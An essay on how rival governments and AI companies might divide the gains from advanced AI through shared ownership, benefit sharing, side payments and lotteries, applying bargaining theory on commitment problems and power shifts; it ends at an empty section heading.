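# Dividing the gains from advanced AI among rivals: shared ownership, benefit sharing, side payments and lotteries

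## What rivals in AI would have to divide

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence at and beyond the present frontier. Its later stages include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans at essentially all economically useful mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Governments and companies are competing to build such systems, and many of the people directing the competition believe that the first to succeed will leave little for anyone else. This belief makes a settlement look pointless, since it is hard to see what the winner could offer the losers that would be worth having.

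Researchers, companies and governments have nevertheless proposed ways to divide the gains, including jointly owned laboratories, pledges to share profits, and lotteries. Here, "the AI prize" means everything that a leader in advanced AI might gain. Judging the proposals requires some idea of who is competing for the prize, what it consists of, and why sharing it could leave every competitor better off than racing for it.

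### The rivals

The United States and China lead in AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wrote in January 2026 that China was second only to the United States in AI capabilities and the country most likely to overtake it (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). President Trump describes a contest with a single winner. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that America was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

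The question came up because a day earlier Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had asked the leading companies to admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments to attempt some coordination with authoritarian ones. The reactions collected in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) show little common ground. Trump saw a conspiracy that benefits China and Chinese state media saw an American strategy of containment, so Washington and Beijing each thought the proposal would benefit the other side. European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

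In late September the two governments agreed to a standing dialogue on AI, due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House said the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but researchers keep the word for the far stage defined above. In November the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both agreements concern conduct, and neither gives the side that falls behind any share of the gains.

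Companies are also rivals with their own stakes, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. In the essay that Axios covered, Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres, train the strongest models and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day.

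People disagree about whether a company and its government count as one rival or two, and foreign governments may decide before that is settled. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that the American government buys AI for military use from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, under awards with a ceiling of $200 million, and that adversaries may assume close ties even where few exist. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

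Most other states are not competing to lead in AI. Clare, Manning and Dennis observe in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that AI development is concentrated in a few rich countries and China, so most nations may come to rely on foreign systems while having little influence over their development. These states want different things from a division of the gains than a near-equal rival does. They also have less bargaining power because they are less able to disrupt the race.

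### Why the first builder might take everything

The argument is that a small lead in AI grows into a large one, which then gives the leader power over everyone else.

The lead can grow if AI systems help to build their successors, because a company six months ahead gets a better research tool six months sooner and can use it to develop the next system. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Patell and Guest give the same compounding effect as one reason why the United States might obtain powerful AI well before other countries. But a follower's research also speeds up once its own systems are good enough, so it is unclear how far a lead could widen.

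The second step is more speculative. Patell and Guest list the ways people expect a lead in AI to become power: new offensive or defensive weapons, devastating cyberattacks, skilfully designed influence campaigns, perhaps even an escape from nuclear deterrence. The end result would be what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and to keep doing so. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible.

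A government that fears a rival's lead in AI has reason to act before it finds out whether the fear is justified. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the worst case, in which the leader uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that expects trampling may attack first and accept some risk of nuclear war, or it may hurry its own AI development and drop precautions to keep pace.

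The belief has already influenced policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and expertise partly because officials thought that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe how talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which officials then cite as evidence of a race. They compared what the American government, Chinese state media and online commentators in both countries wrote about DeepSeek, the Chinese firm whose R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained R1 on reduced-specification chips that Nvidia made for sale in China under American export controls. American officials took the model's success as proof that the controls leaked and needed tightening,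 while Chinese state media took it as proof that the blockade had failed and that China should rely on itself. Liu and Widder conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question.

They may be right, but a settlement would still be difficult, because two governments that believe they are in a winner-takes-all race would behave mostly as if they were in one.

### What the prize contains

People who speak of "winning AI" usually run four things together.

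One thing to divide is income, meaning the profits of the companies that sell AI and the wider growth it brings. This is the easiest part to count. Another is access to AI systems and the computing power they run on. A customer who sends requests to a system over the internet can be cut off by the owner at any time, whereas someone who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without permission, given enough computing power. Access may matter more than money to many countries. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a government would presumably rather have the cures than money.

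The third part is decision rights over which systems to train, when to release them, who may use them and for what. At present a handful of companies make most of these decisions, subject to their governments. The last part is power and security, meaning the ability to coerce others and to resist coercion. Power differs from the other parts because one country's military superiority requires another's inferiority, whereas a cure in one country takes nothing away from another.

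Rivals in AI would have to divide income, technology, decision rights and military power, and a party could do well on one of these and badly on another. Clare and colleagues study benefit sharing, the deliberate transfer of AI's gains to others. They identify three things a leader could transfer: the resources for developing AI (computing power, training, data and know-how), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. They find that money gives recipients the most freedom but may do nothing for a country that wants a part in developing the technology. Access is comparatively easy to grant, but some arrangements create dependence that the leading state can exploit. Sharing resources lets a country build its own AI but also spreads technology with dangerous uses. Decision rights and military power are not separate categories in this scheme, although a country with its own chips and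 engineers would gain some of each. Power frightens rivals most, so a generous share of the income may not reassure them.

Some of the prize will also spread without any agreement. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly released models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. This weakens the case for treating income and ordinary access as a prize that one winner keeps. It applies much less to the strongest systems, which a government may well decide to withhold.

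### Why a division can beat a fight

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, but the fight destroys a fifth of its value. Each side then expects half of 0.8, which is 0.4. Both sides prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4 to fighting, so A's share can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Political scientists call the set of such splits the bargaining range.

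*War as a Commitment Problem*, by the political scientist Powell, gives the general case. If A would win a fight with probability *p* and fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so if they don't fight, the two sides have an extra *d* to share. This is true even when one side is stronger. If *p* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.2, A expects 0.56 and B expects 0.24. A's share must then be between 0.56 and 0.76 for both sides to do at least as well as by fighting, which leaves B with at least 0.24.

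In AI the fight may be a war or the race itself. The losses from a race are harder to measure than the damage of a war, and include duplicated spending, skipped precautions, and the risk of an accident or a preventive attack. Amodei argues that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, makes the dangers of AI more acute. If he is right, *d* is large and rivals could save a good deal by settling.

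The arithmetic assumes that the two sides agree on the odds of winning. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), whose account of the bargaining range Powell builds on, shows what can happen when they don't. In its example, two sides dispute a prize of $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, neither should settle for less than $30. If each is certain of winning, each holds out for $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Rivals in AI run a similar risk. Anthropic maintains that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated DeepSeek's R1 for putting China in front, according to Liu and Widder.

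A second assumption is that the prize can be divided into shares of any size. An indivisible prize can go to only one party, or can be split in only a few ways. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one of them could hold. That dispute set off the Franco-Prussian war of 1870. In the arithmetic above, if A takes an indivisible prize whole, B gets nothing and would rather fight for 0.4. One remedy is a side payment, which is something of value from outside the disputed prize that makes a settlement acceptable. If A keeps the prize and gives B money, territory or trade terms worth 0.5, both again do better than by fighting. States have paid each other for land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon and Powell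 both doubt that indivisibility by itself can explain a war.

The commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer fails because one side will later have the motive and the power to break it, worries them more. Suppose A and B agree to split the prize equally, but most of it will arrive later, when A's chance of winning a fight will have risen from 0.5 to 0.95. Fighting will then be worth 0.76 to A, more than the half it was promised. A will demand at least that much, leaving B with 0.24 at most. Fighting today is worth 0.4 to B, so B may foresee this and fight now, even though both sides would have preferred the equal split. A power shift is a change over time in what each party could secure by force or by going it alone. A country that pulls far ahead in AI would produce an unusually big one.

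### Four kinds of division

Proposals for dividing the AI prize fall into four kinds, and side payments can accompany any of them.

- **Shared ownership:** several states or companies own the project that builds the system, and decide together how to use it.
- **Shared income:** one party builds and controls the system and pays part of the proceeds to others.
- **Guaranteed access:** the owner promises other parties the use of certain systems or of computing power.
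- **Chance:** the parties let a random draw, with odds agreed beforehand, settle who gets the prize or who controls it.

Each of the four arrangements could give every rival more than it expects from a race. Clare and colleagues count this among the motives for benefit sharing, since a share for the runner-up makes losing seem less bad and so weakens the urge to race recklessly. It is harder to tell which arrangements a party would still honour once it had become much stronger than its rivals, and all four should be judged on that.

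Patell and Guest give two reasons why a promise made now might later be broken. First, if AI brings enormous growth, a fine or forfeited deposit that would hurt today could become trivial to the party that owes it. Second, intentions change, because officials leave office and because people who come within reach of overwhelming power may start to want things they did not want before. A rival might therefore have good reason to refuse a deal even if it believes the promise and trusts the people who made it.

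## Bargaining theory: lotteries, payments and the effect of a power shift

Political scientists and economists have developed a theory of deals that no court will enforce. They usually apply it to two states that dispute territory, but it needs only two parties, a prize that both want, and a costly way for either to seize it. Governments that compete over AI fit this description. Two companies in the same country fit it less well, because one can sue the other for breach of contract, at least while both remain weaker than the state.

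### Prizes that are hard to divide

Part of the AI prize, such as sole control of the most capable system, may be impossible to split. Fearon (1995) thought rivals could usually get around this kind of difficulty. Most disputes cover several issues, so a side that gives way on one can ask for something on another, which works much like a side payment in money. If an issue allows only two outcomes, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to hand out construction contracts.

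States seldom settle disputes like this. In the quarrel over the Spanish throne, the two candidates could in principle have reigned in turn, perhaps three years for the Habsburg and one for the Hohenzollern. Fearon doubts that anyone considered this, since alternating kings would have violated so many conventions that the scheme could not have worked domestically. When a disputed issue cannot be divided, he thinks the cause is usually domestic politics more than the nature of the issue. Rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries traded land fairly freely. Later rulers found it harder, partly because nationalism had made giving up land more politically damaging.

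AI could become indivisible in the same way. A president who has told voters that "whoever wins AI wins" would have trouble presenting a half share as a success, even if sharing were technically feasible.

### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Fearon allowed that a truly indivisible prize might leave no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Powell disagreed in 2006, arguing that the two sides can always gamble for the prize instead. A fight over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, in which each side wins with some probability and the fighting destroys part of the prize's value. An actual lottery can give each side the same odds without the damage.

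In the earlier example of two evenly matched sides and a prize worth 1, fighting is worth 0.4 to each side and a fair coin toss is worth 0.5. A lottery is also better when the sides are unevenly matched. If A has a 70% chance of winning a fight, a lottery with the same odds is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, while fighting is worth 0.56 and 0.24. Attitudes to risk don't change the comparison, because the lottery and the fight offer the same chances of winning.

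The loser of the coin toss can still fight. Suppose A wins. B now holds nothing, but its forces are as strong as before, so fighting is still worth 0.4 to it. B was sincere when it agreed to the toss, which was then worth 0.5 to it, but after losing it prefers 0.4 to zero and fights. Powell compares this to arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute save legal costs by going to an arbitrator, but only if the loser cannot then take the case to court anyway. He concludes that indivisibility is one form of the commitment problem.

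A could get B to abide by the result by paying B at least 0.4 from outside the prize. The toss would then decide who gets the object and who gets the compensation, so B would have much less at stake.

The result of a lottery might hold without any payment if the prize makes the winner stronger. If possession of the prize raised A's chance of winning a fight to 0.95, fighting would be worth only 0.04 to B, so B would have little reason to try. A lottery for control of a very powerful AI project might therefore hold better than a lottery for a province, once the winner had taken control. Until then, B could still fight on equal terms. B would also be risking more than the prize, because a winner that strong could go on to take things that were never part of the draw. Rivals who wanted to settle control of AI by lottery would have to hold the draw while they were still close to equal, and the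 loser would have to accept that risk. Laboratory experiments can test whether people accept and honour coin tosses.

### How large a power shift breaks a deal

Powell also worked out how big a change in power has to be to ruin a settlement. In his model, A and B share a prize that arrives in instalments, say yearly, each worth 1. They can divide this year's instalment, but they cannot commit to a division of later ones. In any year either side can fight, and the winner takes all the instalments from then on, less the fraction *d* that the fight destroys. Both sides know that A will be stronger next year.

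Gains that arrive later count for less. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of 1 received a year from now. If *δ* is 0.9, an endless series of yearly instalments of 1, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on. This total, *V*, equals 1/(1 − *δ*), or 10. Let *a* and *a*′ be what A would get on average by fighting this year and next year, and let *b* be what B would get on average by fighting this year.

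B is at its strongest now, so A has to offer it at least *b* to prevent a fight. The most that A can offer has two parts:

1. A can hand over the whole of this year's instalment, which is worth 1.
2. From next year on, A can always get *a*′ by fighting, so it will never settle for less. B can expect at most what is left, *V* − *a*′, and since that lies a year away it is worth *δ*(*V* − *a*′) today.

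The largest offer that B has any reason to believe is therefore 1 + *δ*(*V* − *a*′). B fights if *b* is larger than this. Since 1 + *δV* is the same as *V*, one can subtract *a* from both sides and rearrange to get Powell's condition for failure:

*δa*′ − *a* > *V* − (*a* + *b*)

The left side measures how much A's power grows from one year to the next. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is the whole prize minus what the two sides could get by fighting. The deal fails when A's power grows by more than the surplus.

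Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 this year to 0.9 next year and stays there, and that fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. The outcome depends on the discount factor.

| | *δ* = 0.9 | *δ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prize (*V*) | 10 | 5 |
| A fights this year (*a*) | 4 | 2 |
| B fights this year (*b*) | 4 | 2 |
| A fights next year (*a*′) | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Growth in A's power (*δa*′ − *a*) | 2.48 | 0.88 |
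| Surplus that peace saves | 2 | 1 |
| Most that A can credibly offer B | 3.52 | 2.12 |
| Result | B fights | The deal holds |

With a discount factor of 0.9, A can credibly offer B 3.52, but B can get 4 by fighting, so B fights. With a discount factor of 0.8, A can offer 2.12 and B can get only 2 by fighting, so B accepts the deal. The outcomes differ because A can hand over only this year's instalment before it grows stronger, and that instalment is a tenth of the whole prize in the first case and a fifth in the second. In this example, B fights if the discount factor is above about 0.83.

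Patience makes the deal harder to keep, even though people who expect to deal with each other for years normally have a reason to behave. Fearon explains why with the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would rather live in peace than duel, but the promise of future dealings cannot restrain them, because the victim of a betrayal will not be around to retaliate. Similarly, a side that expects to be overwhelmed cannot count on being able to retaliate later.

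For very patient parties, B fights if A's chance of winning rises by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). When fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, this threshold is 0.25, so a rise from 0.5 to anything above 0.75 will break the deal. When fighting would destroy more than a third of the prize, even a rise from 0.5 to certain victory would not break it. Powell finds the same threshold for surprise attacks. When fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, no division is safe if a side's chance of winning is more than 0.25 higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first, because a side that chooses to talk gives that advantage to the other. AI that made sudden cyberattacks decisive could make every division between two rivals unsafe, even if neither was pulling ahead.

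The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose *δ* is 0.9 and A's chance still goes from 0.5 to 0.9, but in four yearly steps of 0.1. A can now give B four whole instalments before it reaches full strength. Its best credible offer rises to about 5.28, more than the 4 that B could get by fighting. A "year" here is the time B needs to notice the change and respond. If AI systems speed up AI research as sharply as Amodei described in September 2026, a lead might open within a few months, and B might have only one chance to act.

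This holds even if B does not expect an invasion. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. A stronger Russia could hurt Germany and Austria without attacking them, by pressing its interests in the Balkans and endangering the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and Fearon thinks it was hardly worth proposing. Likewise, a government that falls behind in AI may fear years of bad trade terms and unwelcome demands more than it fears war.

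### Why early payment is difficult

The instalments in Powell's model are all the same size. The AI prize probably grows, since today's profits are small beside what people expect from AGI or superintelligence, which leaves a future leader with less to hand over at the start. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, at which the deal held with equal instalments, but this year's instalment is worth only 0.2 and every later one is worth 1. The whole prize is then worth 4.2, and B can get 1.68 by fighting now. A can credibly offer only 0.2 today and 1.12 from later years, a total of 1.32, so the deal fails even though the odds and the damage are the same as before.

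A could close the gap by paying from something other than the prize. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) surveys the formal models and shows that war does not occur if side payments have no upper limit and both sides are equally well informed, even though neither can commit to future conduct. Because war destroys part of the prize, in every period some payment makes the threatening side just willing to keep the peace and still leaves the payer better off than fighting. The recipient can demand more later, and both sides take that into account when they agree on today's payment.

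In the example with equal instalments and a discount factor of 0.9, A was short by 0.48, about half of one year's prize. If A has that much in its treasury, it can give B this year's instalment plus the 0.48. A then keeps 6 of the total value of 10, compared with the 4 it would have got by fighting.

Baliga and Sjöström then consider the case in which a country cannot pay more than it currently produces. A country whose wealth lies in the future might try to borrow against it, but lenders, like the rival, cannot force a sovereign state to pay later, so they may refuse the loan. The country could also hand over the source of the wealth, if it can be transferred. Land can be, though there may be a taboo against giving it up in peacetime. Engineers' skills are harder to transfer, although the engineers could train the other side's people. If neither borrowing nor a transfer is possible, war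 may be the only way to get at the asset, and the two sides may fight even though they agree about everything.

The leading AI states have large economies outside AI and could pay substantial sums in advance if their voters allowed it. A young AI company is less able to do so, since most of what it could offer is a claim on future profits.

Payments can also encourage rivals to arm. In the first model in Baliga and Sjöström's survey, each country divides its resources between weapons and consumer goods, and the richer one can then pay the poorer one to keep the peace. Suppose the rich country has resources of 8 and the poor one has 1, and a war would cost the poor country 0.5 and the rich one more than 1. The poor country puts everything into weapons, the rich one spends 2 on them, and the rich one then pays 1.5 to avoid a war. The payment prevents the war, but a third of the two countries'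 combined resources has gone into weapons. Both sides arm because the size of the payment depends on how a war would go. A scheme that paid AI runners-up according to how much trouble they could cause would reward them for building up the means to cause it, and so might intensify the race it was supposed to end.

The result on unlimited payments also assumes that both sides have the same information. If the rich country cannot tell whether the poor one would go to war, the poor one may arm as a bluff. The rich country then has to refuse some demands, and when it refuses a serious one, war follows. *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared, 2010) studies repeated demands on a country that has private information about what its concessions cost, and finds that temporary wars can break out even under the most efficient arrangements the two sides could sustain. An AI leader that had promised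 to share its gains would likewise know much better than its rivals how much it could afford to give.

### Shares that make the recipient stronger

Money is the simplest thing to hand over, but a rival may ask for chips, engineers or a copy of the AI system, each of which would change what it could demand next time. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this problem with territory. Each year one state demands some land, and the other can give it up or fight. The division they agree on determines each side's odds of winning a war the following year.

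Fearon finds that a weaker state will give in to a series of demands for land, even though each concession invites another, provided that small transfers of land only slightly change the odds of winning a war. The stronger state keeps each demand small enough that the weaker state would rather concede than fight. Strategists call this salami tactics.

This process can be slow. Suppose that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, the discount factor is 0.9, holding all the land for ever is worth 10, and a war would cost the conceding state 2. The other state then takes 2 per cent of all the land every year. If the two start with equal shares, the conceding state disappears after 25 years without a war. If land brought no military advantage, the other state would take 20 per cent at once and stop there. The conceding state therefore gives up less at a time when concessions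 weaken it, but in this example it eventually loses everything.

When extra land does little for a state's military chances, shares drift towards a rough balance from almost any starting point. When a little extra land improves those chances a lot, the side that starts ahead takes all or nearly all of the other's land. It is uncertain which case fits AI, but a self-reinforcing research lead would put it in the second, more dangerous one.

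War becomes possible again in Fearon's model when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power. His examples are mountain barriers, rivers and strategic ground such as the Golan Heights. A state that would accept many small losses may fight over a single ridge. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Winter War followed. In an earlier article, Fearon attributed the refusal largely to the belief that Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Powell later argued that Fearon's model makes war too easy, because the losses from fighting become negligible relative to the prize when the parties are very patient. If war always destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, only a large jump in power will cause it. When that fraction is a fifth, the jump has to be at least 0.25.

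Computing power comes in small units, so a state could transfer it a little at a time. A copy of a system's model weights is harder to divide, because a state either has one or does not.

Paying gradually has a further advantage when the recipient is making the threats. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) find that a weaker party facing repeated threats of war can appease the aggressor better with a continuous stream of payments than with a lump sum. An aggressor that threatens again risks losing the remaining payments, but has nothing to lose if it has already received a lump sum. They also find that such a peace agreement can sustain itself even if the payments shift the balance of power, as long as both parties are risk-neutral, but may not be possible if they are risk-averse.

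This result need not conflict with the case for early payment, because the two concern different recipients. B needs its share at once because its strength is about to fade, while A, whose strength will last, needs a reason to go on behaving well, such as a steady income that it would lose by breaking the deal. A lasting division of the AI prize may need both kinds of payment.

### Bargaining over power itself

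All these deals take A's rise as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't agree to rise less. He shows that if two states can also trade military capabilities, war never happens in a two-period model with full information, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up some strength today, which limits what it can demand tomorrow, so the other side does not need to trust it.

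In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, A would have to give up only part of its advantage. If it reduced its future chance of winning from 0.9 to about 0.83 and let B have this year's instalment, B would do as well as by fighting. A would keep 6, the same as if it paid the 0.48 in cash.

Chadefaux gives several historical cases. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the First World War, Britain and the United States were building warships against each other while Japan expanded its fleet. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited all three navies, along with those of France and Italy. By Secretary of State Henry Stimson's later account, the United States destroyed thirteen older battleships and the new ones it was building, which would have formed the most powerful fleet in the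 world.

The first partition of Poland, in 1772, shows that rivals may settle a dispute by taking from a third party. Russia's victories over Turkey had alarmed Austria, and Austria received Polish land to restore the balance of power. Most countries today are bystanders to the AI race, much as Poland was to that quarrel, and a bargain between the leaders could leave them worse off.

Several things can prevent a state from trading away its power, and most of them apply to AI:

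- **Some strengths cannot change hands.** Knowledge, training and experience stay where they are. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such strengths count for little without material ones. An AI developer could not make its researchers forget what they know, but it could give up the chips that they need.
- **Wealth turns into power.** A country can scrap warships and still outgrow its neighbours, and Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economy to reassure anyone. AI has this problem in a severe form if the same system can design medicines and plan cyberattacks, since a leader could hardly give up the second ability and keep the first.
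- **Other rivals are watching.** A state that weakens itself to satisfy one neighbour also becomes weaker against the rest. With three states, Chadefaux shows, this can be reason enough to fight. An American AI company that slowed down to reassure an American competitor would lose ground to Chinese ones as well.
- **Leaders answer to people at home.** In 1930 an assassin attacked Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi, who had signed a follow-up naval treaty that the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as treason.

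Chadefaux also revisits Fearon's result on salami tactics, which assumes that both sides care equally about the future. If the rising side cares much less about the future than the declining side does, it may refuse to make a large concession now, and war becomes possible again.

Any agreement that leaves both sides armed also requires them to spend money every year on guarding against each other. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ready indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union might drive the United States into war or some kind of dictatorship, and that the country might have to consider starting a war at a time of its own choosing. As a rough illustration, suppose fighting destroys a fifth of the prize and the winner can then stop spending on defence. Peace leaves the two sides with less in total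 than war once they together spend more than a fifth of every instalment on guarding against each other. An AI agreement that needed very heavy inspection could reach the same limit.

### Four questions for any division

Four questions from the theory apply to any arrangement for dividing the AI prize. In each, A is the side that will become stronger.

1. Does the share arrive before the power shift? B can insist on whatever it receives while it is still able to fight. Anything due later will depend on what A is then willing to give, and a dividend from future AI profits is entirely of this kind.

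2. Who physically holds the share afterwards? In Powell's model B uses up each instalment in the year it arrives, so A can never recover it. Real shares last longer, and A could try to take them back. It would find that harder with computers that stand on B's territory under B's guard than with an account on A's own servers, which A can close in a moment.

3. What would taking it back cost? If A's chance of winning a fight has risen to 0.9, it will respect an equal split only if breaking it would destroy at least 44 per cent of the prize. If A is certain to win, the figure is half. Technical and legal devices for binding a stronger party have to raise the cost of breaking the deal to something like this level.

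4. Does the stronger side still gain by keeping the deal? A may go on paying if B supplies something that A cannot replace, such as specialised machines for making chips. This can change over the life of an agreement, because A's own AI may one day produce whatever B used to sell.

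## Which parts of the AI prize can be shared, and what a share is worth

A share of the AI prize may be money, access to AI systems, a vote, or military strength relative to a neighbour's. Some of these can be divided more finely than others, and some are much easier for the giver to take back.

Income is the easiest part to divide, because a company can pay out any fraction of its profits to any number of people, and they can spend the money on whatever they lack. But money might not matter much if AI ended scarcity, Cullen O'Keefe said in a talk on the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI firms commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. He added that it is unclear whether firms would then pay out money or vouchers for their own services. Recipients paid in vouchers would depend on the firm's willingness to keep serving them.

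Owners can divide access too, by hours of computing power, by number of users or by which abilities they switch on. Many people can use the same model at once, so sharing it takes little beyond computing power. The owner can also withdraw access, unless the recipient holds the model weights. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suggest in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that other countries could obtain a leader's weights by threatening war or by withholding parts that chip factories need. Their copy would still fall behind as the leader trained new systems.

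Decision rights can be shared through votes and vetoes. These could be the most valuable part of the prize because, as MacAskill and Hadshar explain, the first project to build AGI must choose the written rules that the system will follow, and a board that can change those rules controls the system and probably its successors. But a party's power is not proportional to its votes. Under majority rule, a party with 49 per cent of the votes can always be outvoted by a party with 51, while a party with 1 per cent and a veto can block any decision. A veto is mainly insurance. In MacAskill and Hadshar's simplified model, the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four such leaders must all agree, the chance falls to 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the four leaders' choices are independent, which seems optimistic for allies who would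 face the same temptation at the same time. A veto also protects nobody if the people who run the computers ignore it.

Two rival countries can share security, since both can be safe from conquest, but they can't share military superiority. Patell and Guest note that at points in the Cold War the United States deliberately arranged its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some capacity to win a nuclear war. A government that wants superiority only to be safe could make a similar trade over AI.

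### Why a small share might be enough

The richer most people are, the less they care about an extra thousand dollars. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues that this ought to make the gains from superintelligence unusually easy to share, because the total could be so large.

Suppose A and B each have wealth of 1. If they race, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner will end up with 1,000 while the loser will still have 1. Suppose also that each side values wealth by its logarithm to base 10, so that every tenfold increase is equally welcome. Wealth of 1 then has a value of 0 and wealth of 1,000 a value of 3, so racing has an average value of 1.5, the same as having about 32 for certain. Each side would therefore accept a little over 3 per cent of the prize instead of racing, even though the race would bring it about 500 on average. An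 equal split, with a value of 2.7 to each, is far better for both than the race.

The bargaining range in this example runs from about 3 to 97 per cent, although racing destroys nothing. It exists only because both sides dislike the risk. How wide it is depends on how evenly matched they are:

| Chance of winning the race | Smallest acceptable share if every unit of wealth counts equally | Smallest acceptable share with logarithmic values |
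|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% |

A side with a 90 per cent chance of winning would accept no less than half the prize, and a near-certain winner wants nearly all of it. Sharing requires little sacrifice only while nobody knows who will win.

Bostrom and colleagues make the same point using John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. Nobody can be sure who will build advanced AI, or when, so most parties would gain from something like an insurance scheme that redistributed part of the proceeds. Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to power, saying that most people would much prefer certain control over their own life to a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

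Bostrom had already proposed a "common good principle" for rivals to agree on early, which holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, explains his view that cooperation is best begun before people know who will benefit most, but is hard to begin then because few people yet think the project important. One participant in the group objected that everyone would support the principle until some party pulled ahead, and that this party would then be unlikely to share. The table supports the objection, at least for a party that has promised nothing.

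Diminishing value also makes a promise to share easier to keep once the race is over. If a winner with 1,000 gives away 3 per cent, the value of its wealth falls only from 3 to 2.987. The winner would do better to keep its promise if breaking it carried even a 0.5 per cent risk of reducing its wealth to 1. For an equal split, the risk would have to be about 10 per cent, or about 50 per cent if every unit of wealth counted equally. Enforcement can therefore be much weaker when the winner gains little value from extra wealth.

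Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of it would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. That much growth takes about six doublings. World output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about two centuries. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level AI.

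A state that became rich enough could likewise give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1 per cent of its income. Raising that share to 10 per cent might make little difference. Bostrom and colleagues therefore care less about increasing how much a future winner gives on average than about lowering the chance that it gives nothing. They think this could be done either by spreading influence among many actors with different values or by making sure that a single dominant actor is at least slightly generous. Only spreading influence gives recipients their own means of protecting what they receive.

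They also think people with no bargaining power are owed a share. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears some of the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she benefit if it goes well. Rivals bargaining over how to stop a race have no selfish reason to include her.

### When plenty is not enough

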